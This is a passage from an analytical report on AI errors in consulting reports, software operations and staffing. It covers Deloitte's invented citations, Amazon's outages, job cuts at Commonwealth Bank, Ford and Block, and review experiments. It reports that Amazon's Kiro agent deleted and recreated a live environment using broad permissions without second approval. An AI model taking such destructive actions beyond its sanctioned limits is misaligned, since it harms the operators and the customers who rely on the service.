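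In its letter of 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the client knew the cause of the errors. Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised to her department but had never attributed the errors to generative AI. She asked Deloitte to correct the record, which HCAMag reports it later did. Deloitte's covering letter for the corrected report mentioned a new disclosure about the code analysis, which the client had approved, but none about the citations or the court summary.

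Deloitte paid the refund as a firm, and its chief executive apologised. The consequences for individuals are less clear. An unnamed source told the Australian Financial Review that the partner responsible was "retiring" from the firm (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). The newspaper didn't name the partner, and "retiring" leaves open whether Deloitte forced the departure. Natalie James, who heads the employment department, said she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI's output, but she didn't know how many. So it isn't publicly known whether Deloitte penalised the person who entered the prompts, the reviewers or the people who set the deadlines.

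The Department of Finance began its own inquiry into whether Deloitte had breached the code of conduct for government suppliers. In October, it asked how the firm knew that other projects didn't have similar problems. The inquiry was still open in December 2025, and officials said they could seek more money if they found a breach. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) adds that the department was also reviewing Deloitte's status as an approved supplier. The department's February briefing, *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), states that three reports to the Senate had recorded no breaches of the code. Those reports cover only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, so Deloitte's contract was too small to appear in them.

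Even so, Deloitte had to explain itself more fully than the insurers did to most patients. Its client could ask for money back, demand written answers and decide whether to hire the firm again, while a patient with a denied claim can do none of these things.

### Other consulting reports with false citations

Deloitte's Canadian firm had also given a government client a report with similar errors. Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with its shortage of doctors and nurses, and released it in May 2025. That November the Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited papers that don't exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Some of the invented papers supported conclusions about cost-effectiveness, so they bore more directly on the analysis than most of those in the Australian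 report. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI selectively "to support a small number of research citations", and it stood by its recommendations.

The Independent found at least four such citations, according to FIPA's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. An accounting watchdog said it couldn't investigate a complaint about them. The province's health department also stood by the report, saying its long-term value lay in a model for forecasting staffing needs. In January 2026, the province introduced new contracting templates and forms as safeguards, Canadian Accountant reports.

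The cases that emerged in 2026 mostly involve papers that firms published to attract business, not work for a client. EY's Canadian firm withdrew a study of loyalty programmes used to market its cybersecurity services, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* (2026). Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* (2026) reports that 16 of the study's 27 citations were to non-existent sources and another four were in doubt. KPMG also retracted a paper, which Moon's *A report on the benefits of AI* (2026) describes as covering what companies can gain from the technology.

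Four reports by PwC's Middle East firm had faulty footnotes, according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times. One of them, a guide to using AI agents, cited a teenage blogger with 280 followers for a claim about JPMorgan. PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" but did not explain how the errors had got in. In November 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported an accusation that an Accenture paper contained up to 15 invented citations and case studies.

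Deloitte admitted using AI in both of its reports. The evidence of AI use in the marketing papers is mostly indirect. The findings about EY, KPMG and PwC came from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and benefits from the publicity. Others can fairly easily check its claims that sources don't exist, and the Financial Times verified its findings on PwC. Its estimate of a 72% chance that AI wrote the whole EY text deserves less weight because it depends on GPTZero's own detector. The evidence is stronger for one PwC footnote, where a link still contained a tag naming ChatGPT. This suggests that somebody found the source through ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report.

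These discoveries don't show how often consultants publish false citations, because GPTZero and journalists were looking for bad examples. But Raconteur reports that 76% of firms surveyed by the Management Consultancies Association, a British trade body, said they used AI for research and information gathering. Lawyers have also submitted false citations to courts, where the judge and the opposing side have reason to look them up. A marketing paper has no opposing side and no paying client, so its readers may have even less reason to check the footnotes than the Australian officials did.

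## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026: AI tools, job cuts and a dispute over review

Deloitte's false citations stayed on a government website for weeks before an academic noticed them. A mistake in live software can stop customers from paying within minutes, so the company notices it quickly and any dispute is mostly about the cause. Amazon has had two such disputes. In December 2025, a tool for tracking cloud costs failed for 13 hours after engineers let an AI agent make changes. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. Newspapers citing staff and internal documents connected both episodes to AI tools. Amazon blamed user error for the first and said AI had only a small part in the second.

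### Code review and production access

At a large software company, an engineer who wants to alter a program submits the new code, called a change. In *code review*, a colleague reads the change, asks questions, and either approves it or sends it back. Automated tests also run the new code on cases with known correct results. The company then deploys the change to *production*, the live system that customers use.

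Engineers can also alter production directly, for example by restarting a server during an emergency. Their *role*, the set of permissions attached to their account, determines what they can do. A direct command may skip code review, so companies often want a second person to approve it. An AI agent that works through an engineer's account can use the same permissions and issue commands faster than the engineer can read them.

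At a company conference in December 2025, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, discussed how AI affects code review. According to the Japanese journalist 大谷 (2026), in *ありがとうヴァーナー 「自らの仕事に誇りを持て」は働くすべての人に向けたエール*, Vogels said that people come to understand code by writing it, whereas a reviewer of machine-written code has to work out what it does before judging whether it is right. He called this burden "verification debt". He recommended more review between colleagues and said that developers can't blame the AI if their code breaks the rules.

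Amazon had good reason to want the tools. Chief executive Andy Jassy said that Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, had helped cut the average time to upgrade an application from 50 developer days to a few hours. TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, which cited that claim in May 2025, also reported that many engineers were spending less time on ideas and more on reviewing AI output.

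### December 2025: Kiro and the cost tool

A 13-hour interruption in December affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. Four people told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the service ran. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

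Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was a misconfigured access role. It called the interruption brief and said it had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to The Decoder. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

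The role limits what Kiro can do, and the authorisation request separately gives the engineer a chance to stop it. A role that was too broad explains why Kiro could make the deletion, but not why the request failed to prevent it. Either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the default so that Kiro no longer requested authorisation. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention", which fits the second possibility better. In that case, Kiro would have moved from advising to acting alone, in the terms used earlier for automated decisions.

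The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident involving Amazon Q. Amazon first told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The company later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier incident happened outside AWS, but Amazon hasn't explained the difference.

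Neither incident caused the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which took many well-known apps offline. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* attributes that outage to an error in the system that translates web names into numerical addresses.

### "User error" as an explanation

Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The permissions did allow anyone using the same role to delete the environment. But an engineer repairing a small fault by hand would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment, and when an agent works without interruptions, the engineer has no such chance to reconsider.

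Amazon also said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and that it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common. To test this, Amazon would have to compare incidents per thousand changes made with AI and without it, but it gave neither rate in its replies. If engineers used AI for 80% of changes and it added no risk, about 80% of outages would still involve AI, so a few such outages are weak evidence against the tools.

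Evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle the matter. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a December 2025 study of 470 proposed changes to open-source software, which found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. CodeRabbit, which did the study, sells code review, and AI models have improved considerably since then. The study also counted issues in proposed changes, and a reviewer might catch many of those issues before they reach customers. But outages can rise even if AI makes no more mistakes per change than people do. A company that deploys twice as many changes, with the same share of bad ones, will have about twice as many failures.

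The phrase "user error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. One person ran Kiro, someone else may have configured the role, and managers had let agents work with an operator's full permissions. The phrase draws attention to the person nearest the machine, like the crumple zones that Elish describes. Amazon's response was more sensible than its wording, since the company changed the access rules instead of publicly blaming an engineer.

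### March 2026: four incidents in a week

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one that lasted nearly six hours, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details. Users sent more than 22,000 reports to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon attributed this outage to "a software code deployment".

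Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's technology, asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes his email and a briefing note. CNBC and Business Insider also obtained internal documents, and The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* describes some of what Business Insider found. Amazon then published a statement disputing much of the coverage.

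| Subject | Reports based on internal documents | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the incidents | The Financial Times quotes the note as linking a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. |
| The deleted reference | Nolan credits CNBC with reporting that the reference to AI disappeared from the document before the meeting. | The statement doesn't mention a deletion. |
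| Extra checks | The Indian Express quotes Treadwell's plan for "controlled friction" in changes to the most important retail systems. | Amazon updated its internal guidance after the one incident. |
| Senior sign-off | The Financial Times reports that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. |
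| The meeting | The Financial Times quotes Treadwell as promising a "deep dive" into the outages. | It was a routine weekly meeting. |

The note described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement counted outages in a single week. AI could have been involved in one outage that week, as Amazon said, and also have been a factor in several over the previous months, as the note said. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice but types the change herself has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code.

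This is close to Amazon's account of the one incident, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI", and that its systems let a user error have a wider impact than they should have. It hasn't said whether this incident was the six-hour outage.

Amazon has a point, because the engineer could have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake. But a wiki page usually shows when someone last edited it and often who wrote it. If the tool presented the advice without those details, the engineer had less reason to doubt it. Whether this was automation bias depends on what other evidence the engineer had, which Amazon hasn't disclosed.

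Someone may have deleted the reference to AI because a closer look showed that AI mattered less than the first draft suggested, or because the reference embarrassed the company. It is also unclear which outlet discovered the deletion, since Roytburg credits the Financial Times rather than CNBC. The original wording shows that someone preparing the meeting considered AI a factor, which is weaker evidence than an investigation of each outage would provide.

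### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

The Financial Times attributes the senior sign-off rule to Treadwell's briefing note, and Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for AI users are false. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* and heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* both present extra review by experienced staff as fact without adding independent evidence.

Broader rules might explain the disagreement. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 Tier-1 systems, the ones that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If this applied to every change to those systems, AI-assisted or not, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI users even though many of them now needed more approvals. Alternatively, Treadwell might have proposed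 the narrower rule and then dropped it. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

A rule for AI-assisted changes would have been awkward to enforce anyway. Most Amazon engineers use AI, so the rule would cover a large share of their work. Reviewers would also depend on colleagues to admit when they had used AI, and an engineer in a hurry would have a reason not to. Verifying which system a change affects is much easier.

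### Adoption targets and job cuts

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. In November 2025 Amazon had encouraged engineers to choose Kiro over outside products, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* reported in February 2026 that data on employees' use of AI was also used in their performance reviews.

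An engineer could meet the weekly target with one small coding task, so the target alone hardly explains why anyone would let an agent change a live system unsupervised. But tracking did distort behaviour. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), employees ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank. This wasted computing power, but nobody has connected it to an outage.

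Amazon also eliminated about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that because of the cuts, their units had to handle more "Sev2s" (incidents that need a rapid response to prevent an outage) each day. One longstanding employee quoted by PC Gamer said the daily work "just feels untenable". Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

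The dates partly support Amazon. The trend in the briefing note began in the third quarter of 2025, before the October cuts, so those cuts can't have started it, though they may have made it worse. Roytburg says the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, who may have reviewed little code. The engineers' experience is also compatible with a steady failure rate, because a team that takes over a departed team's systems will get more alerts even if each system fails no more often. Kiro's release in July 2025 fits the timing better, but the timing is weak evidence that Kiro caused the trend.

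The most direct evidence about review comes from one anonymous Amazon engineer, who told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". The engineer didn't connect this to a particular outage. An overworked reviewer can't explain the December episode, because the reported problem was that no second person had to approve the changes. To tell whether overwork contributed in March, outsiders would need to know who reviewed each faulty change, how long they spent on it and how many other changes were waiting. Amazon's internal reviews might contain this information, but the company publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, according to The Stack.

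### From ten minutes to two and a half

This example is invented and doesn't use Amazon's figures. Each reviewer on a team has 120 minutes a day to review 12 changes, or 10 minutes per change. AI tools then double the number of changes, and half the reviewers leave. Each remaining reviewer now has 48 changes to review in the same 120 minutes, or 2.5 minutes per change.

Lijo's main example assumed that an error takes five minutes to find on average. With the same detection curve, a reviewer would find about 86% of errors in ten minutes but only 39% in two and a half, so the share of bad changes that get through would rise from 14% to 61%. With twice as many changes to review, about nine times as many bad ones would reach customers, even if the AI made no more mistakes per change than people did.

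Productivity gains can produce much of this effect without job cuts. In Computertrends' *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): AI programátory nenahrazuje, ale mění jejich roli*, Stanley, a senior principal engineer at Amazon, discussed a 4.5-fold increase in his teams' releases. If the reviewer's 12 changes also rose 4.5-fold, to 54, she would have about 2.2 minutes for each.

Requiring senior sign-off would lengthen the queue for the reviewers with the least time. Suppose the invented team had four reviewers and now has two, only one of them senior, for 96 changes a day. If junior engineers write 60 of those, the senior reviewer has two minutes for each. She could insist on ten minutes and approve 12, but the other 48 would wait. Extra review then reduces outages mainly by slowing the company down. This may be what Treadwell meant by "controlled friction", and the delay can be worthwhile for a few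 months while engineers fix the underlying problem.

A senior engineer's approval still has some value. Junior colleagues may prepare a change more carefully if they expect her to ask about it, and she may recognise a dangerous change in seconds, especially one that would delete a live environment. Her approval is less useful when a change looks ordinary but rests on a false assumption. CodeRabbit's vice-president of AI, David Loker, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review but would have crashed the firm's database.

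The reviewer can do better by spending more time on changes to critical systems. If 8 of her 48 changes affect such systems, she can spend ten minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the other 40. Amazon's S3 storage team also gives riskier changes more attention. Vogels said that an engineer whose change could affect whether S3 loses data has to stop, list the threats and plan protections against them. The 335-system reset followed the same principle, although two reviews per change still take twice as much reviewing time as one.

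### Tests and limited permissions

Automated tests don't become less thorough as the number of changes grows, and running them on another change takes little effort. Stanley said that the volume of work had made his teams pay more attention to test suites that cover all the code and run every time someone saves it. But tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. Tests of Cost Explorer's code would probably not have stopped an agent with permission to delete the environment the code ran in.

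Human reviewers can't find some errors, however much time they have. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon system that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to analyse how software can behave. In Brooker's example, three computers agreeing on a single value can involve more than 90,000 different orders of events. The system found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, and Amazon is also using it on some of its most important cloud services. Brooker is promoting a product that Amazon offers to selected customers, but his example shows why more reviewers wouldn't solve this problem. The system might not detect an outdated wiki, however.

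Limited permissions, by contrast, reduce the damage from an error that nobody has noticed. If Kiro's role had not allowed it to delete a live environment, the interruption couldn't have happened in the way the Financial Times described, however carelessly the engineer had supervised the tool. Amazon's own explanations support this remedy, since it blamed a role that was too broad in December and systems that let an error spread too far in March.

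Tight permissions can hinder an engineer repairing an outage, who may urgently need powers that she shouldn't have on an ordinary day. Amazon could keep those powers available but require a second person to approve deletions. Even a busy colleague could do this properly, because it would take seconds and involve one obvious question. For most routine changes, tests and narrow permissions probably prevent more harm than another hurried approval. Human review is most useful when someone has to judge whether a change makes sense at all.

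### What Amazon has changed since

After the December interruption, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent. If any colleague can approve a request, the reviewer may not understand the system.

Treadwell called the March checks temporary and said Amazon would also invest in more durable safeguards, both fixed rules and AI agents. A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June. It isn't publicly known which of the reset's requirements Amazon kept.

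Amazon also dropped the Kirorank leaderboard in May 2026. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that the company later gave engineers access to the rival coding tools Claude Code and Codex, though it said 83% of them used Kiro. In an October memo, Amazon told engineers that work that doesn't benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing", and asked them to explain why to their managers. That gives engineers some protection if they decide not to use the tools.

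The same memo called counts of AI use "deeply flawed" as measures of productivity. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that it also criticised counts of code changes and code reviews. A reviewer whose manager counts approvals has a reason to approve quickly, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. But Amazon still considers the figures on AI use useful. Osmonbekov reports that it encourages managers to look at the engineers in the lowest and highest tenths of AI use, to find out why the first group uses so little and whether the second group produces more. An engineer in the lowest tenth may therefore feel pressure to use AI more, whatever the memo says about judgement.

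Outsiders can't yet tell whether the new checks have reduced outages. On Black Friday 2026, one tracking site received 1,452 reports of trouble with Amazon in an hour, compared with about 62 normally, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday*. Amazon had given no cause that morning, and heavy holiday traffic could explain some of the complaints.

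## Ford, Commonwealth Bank and Block: staff cuts, rehiring and who is left to check

Amazon disputes that its job cuts led to more outages, and outsiders can't check whether they did. Three other companies have disclosed more about relying on automation with fewer or less experienced staff. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 redundancies in 2025 after misjudging how many calls its staff would have to answer. Ford hired hundreds of experienced engineers because its automated quality systems weren't good enough, though there is no good evidence that it had fired engineers to make way for those systems. Block, a US payments company, cut over 4,000 jobs in February 2026, attributed the cuts to AI, and has since raised its forecasts.

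### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs and 2,000 calls

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot works out what a caller wants and passes the call to a specialist if necessary. In July the bank declared 45 customer service jobs redundant. Information Age reports that it had about 2,400 contact centre staff.

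The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to AMR Times. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and sending team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank backed down on the job cuts.

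Both claims about the calls could be true, because the bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by more than that. But 2,000 calls would hardly have justified the cuts. Forty-five people on 38-hour weeks work 1,710 hours in total, so the calls would have filled their time only if each took 51 minutes, or about 26 minutes if they spent half their time on other work. The bank may have had other reasons to think it could spare them, but it hasn't published any.

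A Commonwealth Bank spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment was an error and "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and, according to the Finance Sector Union, let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment. The union said managers also admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

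The bank therefore admitted that it had forecast its workload badly, but it did not admit that the bot gave wrong answers. It isn't publicly known how often the bot misunderstood callers. The bad forecast could still have affected checking, since a team leader who is answering calls has less time to supervise colleagues.

The bank kept cutting jobs elsewhere. In February 2026 it announced a three-year, A$90 million programme to help employees build skills and find new roles (Commonwealth Bank, 2026). The same day, The Sydney Morning Herald's *CBA Cuts 300 Jobs as It Prepares Workers for an AI-Driven Shift* (2026) reported 300 redundancies, mostly in technology.

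### Did Ford fire engineers to make way for AI?

Ford's executives admitted something different from what two published accounts reported. Bradley (2026) wrote in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* that Ford had fired many engineers in favour of AI, and Financial Express' *AI no match for engineers?* described Ford as reversing "AI-driven layoffs".

Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" and hadn't got the results it wanted, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality car. He also said it had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Some of them left before Ford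 could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. These engineers may have retired, resigned or lost their jobs.

Ford's white-collar workforce shrank by about 5,300 from its 2020 peak, to about 30,700 in 2025, according to CNBC figures cited by Financial Express. But those figures cover all office jobs and don't show why people left. Ford also hired the veterans over three years, starting around 2023, when generative AI was still new to most companies, so the systems that disappointed it were probably, at least in part, older kinds of automation.

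Not all of the 350 were rehired. TTNews says that many were former employees and others came from suppliers, while Brogang (2026) also counts people whom Ford promoted. Ford (2026) itself puts the number at roughly 300 and doesn't mention any failure of AI. The evidence best supports a less dramatic explanation, that Ford lost expertise for various reasons and expected software to make up for it.

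Ford gave the veterans good conditions for catching errors. They have no daily production schedule to meet, and they run mandatory weekly design reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, did not have the time or the records to question a denial.

Ford still uses AI for inspections. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a system that uses smartphone cameras in 33 plants to check parts such as hose connections. When it alerts the operator, the operator can check the hose to see whether the warning is right. It is much harder to tell whether a new design will fail after five years on the road, and experience helps with that kind of question.

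The results are encouraging, but it is hard to tell what caused them. JD Power (2026) ranked Ford first among mass-market brands for initial quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Over the same few years, Ford also replaced about two-thirds of its senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Its largest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford credits to better software.

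The JD Power survey covers only the first three months of ownership. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America and expected at least $1 billion in warranty and materials costs in 2026. Galhotra reasonably called recalls a "lagging indicator", since many involve cars designed years ago, but he couldn't say when the number of recalls would fall.

### Block cuts nearly half its staff

Block owns Square, which processes payments for shops, and the consumer finance service Cash App. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), chief executive Jack Dorsey announced that the company would cut its staff from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could do more and better work.

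*Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that Block's leaders set the size of the cuts by asking how few people they needed to keep the service running, comply with regulators, and deliver the growth they had promised investors. They kept some extra staff in case they had miscalculated, and Dorsey admits that they had. Within weeks, Block took back about four of the more than 4,000 people it had cut, a much smaller reversal than Commonwealth Bank's. One of those rehired said that the company had blamed a "clerical error", according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026).

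Critics suspected Block of using AI to excuse ordinary cost-cutting, according to Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Block had grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to nearly 13,000 in 2023, according to CTech. Dorsey accepts that Block overhired during the pandemic but says this isn't the whole explanation, because the company also expanded into lending and banking. Zamost, a former head of communications quoted by Futurism, thinks nobody knows how much AI had to do with the cuts, "not even Block itself".

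Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, answered the critics with figures on gross profit per employee. In *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), she puts it at about $500,000 in 2019 and $1 million in 2025, and expects about $2 million in 2026. But the expected doubling in 2026 comes almost entirely from the cuts. If a company removes 40% of its staff and gross profit grows by 18%, as Block then forecast, gross profit per employee rises by 97%, whether AI replaced those people or the company never needed them. The earlier increase is better evidence of efficiency, though Block was already laying people off in 2024 and 2025.

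### Who checks Block's code

AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes to Block's live software in early April, according to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). One of them, Builderbot, made 15% of the changes almost by itself, with people making only the final decision to release them. Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that by June, AI agents were helping to write and review nearly all changes. For the 15%, human review has become little more than sign-off, and Block doesn't publish how long approvers spend on each change or how often they refuse one.

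As evidence that this works, Block reports that incidents after a code change were over 70% less frequent in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and over 40% less frequent than in the previous quarter. This measure is better than Amazon's because it accounts for the number of changes. But the cuts came at the end of February, so most of that quarter preceded them, although Block says the rate kept improving afterwards. The rate can also fall if engineers split the same work into more and smaller changes.

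Customers notice total incidents, which may have fallen much less than incidents per change. Block's engineers each made over 2.5 times as many changes in April as in January. Suppose 40% of the engineers had left. The total number of changes would then be 1.5 times as high, and with 40% fewer incidents per change, total incidents would fall by only 10%. That would still be a good result after losing so many people.

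An AI reviewer may also do better than a hurried colleague. Builderbot compares each change with a broad view of Block's systems, which few engineers could keep in their heads. But Catalini and colleagues warned that an AI reviewer and an AI author could share the same blind spots. Only incidents or an independent sample would then reveal the errors.

### How Block has fared since

Block has done well by most measures. It raised its 2026 gross profit forecast from $12.20 billion in February to $12.63 billion in November, according to CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026). It has had no reported collapse in service and no large-scale rehiring. The case counts against the idea that deep cuts soon force a company to rehire.

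The size of the benefit depends on the profit measure. In the first nine months of 2026, adjusted operating income, which excludes costs such as restructuring and legal charges, rose 68% from a year earlier to about $2.5 billion. Operating income under standard accounting rules fell 42% to about $700 million. These totals combine Block's letters with the third-quarter figures in *Block Quartalszahlen* (2026). Much of the gap should be temporary. In the third quarter, for example, Block took $435 million in charges, mostly for legal matters, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026).

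Lending drove much of the growth, so the rise in profit isn't a reliable measure of what AI achieved. Block's losses on loans and other money owed to it rose 65.6% in the third quarter, to $601.7 million, while the volume of new consumer loans rose 40%. Nothing published connects those losses to the job cuts, and Ahuja says repayment remains strong. But weak checking of loans can stay hidden for a while, because a bad loan earns fees before it defaults.

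### Surveys of regret and rehiring

Two surveys reported by the Croatian news site tportal suggest that reversals are common. In one, from Orgvue, 39% of business leaders had laid off staff because of AI, and 55% of those later admitted that some of the decisions were wrong. In the other, from Robert Half, 32% of US hiring managers had cut a job because of AI and then hired someone for the same or a very similar one.

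Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject, since Orgvue sells workforce-planning software and Robert Half is a recruitment firm. tportal gives neither the sample sizes nor the wording of the questions. The percentages are also shares of managers rather than jobs, so a manager who cut fifty jobs and refilled one would count as a rehirer, and a leader who regretted one dismissal would count among the 55%. If Orgvue's figures are right, about 21% of all the leaders it surveyed regretted at least one decision, and most of the cuts may still have lasted.

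The answers also depend on whether AI was the real reason for the cuts. A January 2026 Oxford Economics report, cited by Fortune (2026), found that many layoffs that chief executives linked to AI were due to past over-hiring. Executives have a reason to cite AI, because it makes a cut look like progress. Block's shares rose almost 20% after its announcement. If the dismissed staff were already surplus, the company can do without them however well its AI works.

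Oxford Economics was writing about earlier layoffs, though. The economist Anton Korinek told Fortune in February that AI had advanced rapidly in the preceding months and that Block's cuts might be the start of a new trend.

### Where future reviewers come from

Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior work can leave a company without future reviewers. An analyst who has built forty forecasts will notice if a furniture maker's orders are forecast to recover too neatly, even if every sum is correct. If her successors never build forecasts themselves, they may not learn to spot such problems.

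The loss takes years to appear. Suppose the bank in the earlier examples hires ten analysts a year, and two from each intake become credit managers after seven years. If it stops hiring in 2026, it saves ten salaries immediately, but new managers keep arriving until 2032. After that, it has to hire managers that other banks trained. Each bank has a reason to leave the training to its rivals, and if they all do, few experienced managers will be available to hire.

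Ford could repair its mistake because former employees and suppliers' engineers still had the knowledge. IBM may be trying to avoid the problem. tportal reports that IBM's AI handles about 94% of routine requests to the personnel department, but that the company planned to triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026. IBM's head of personnel, Nickle LaMoreaux, warned that a prolonged cut in junior hiring could lead to a shortage of skilled people.

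Data on young workers give this argument some support. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly fallen. A firm that keeps its experienced staff and hires fewer beginners would produce this pattern, and its reviews would seem adequate for years.

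Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weaker market for young workers explains at least part of the decline. None of these studies measured whether companies are running short of people who can check AI's work. Measuring that would require following the same firms for a decade or testing their reviewers with planted errors.

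AI may also improve faster than the bank loses its reviewers. If a system makes fewer mistakes than any manager the bank could train, the bank loses little by not training them, and it can partly monitor the system through loan defaults. Where results arrive late or nobody records them, as with wrongly refused loans, the bank still needs people who can judge a file themselves. It could have trainees write some of the memos by hand and compare them with the system's. This would take up some of the time saved but give trainees practice at the work they will later have to check.

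## Experiments on how people check automated output

The companies in the previous sections haven't published how many errors their reviewers miss. Researchers can measure this by showing people suggestions known to be wrong and counting how many they accept. Recent experiments show that people often miss errors they had the means to catch. The reasons are less clear, and hardly any of the experiments recreate the pressure on employees to work fast.

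### Checking figures from emissions reports

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether each figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

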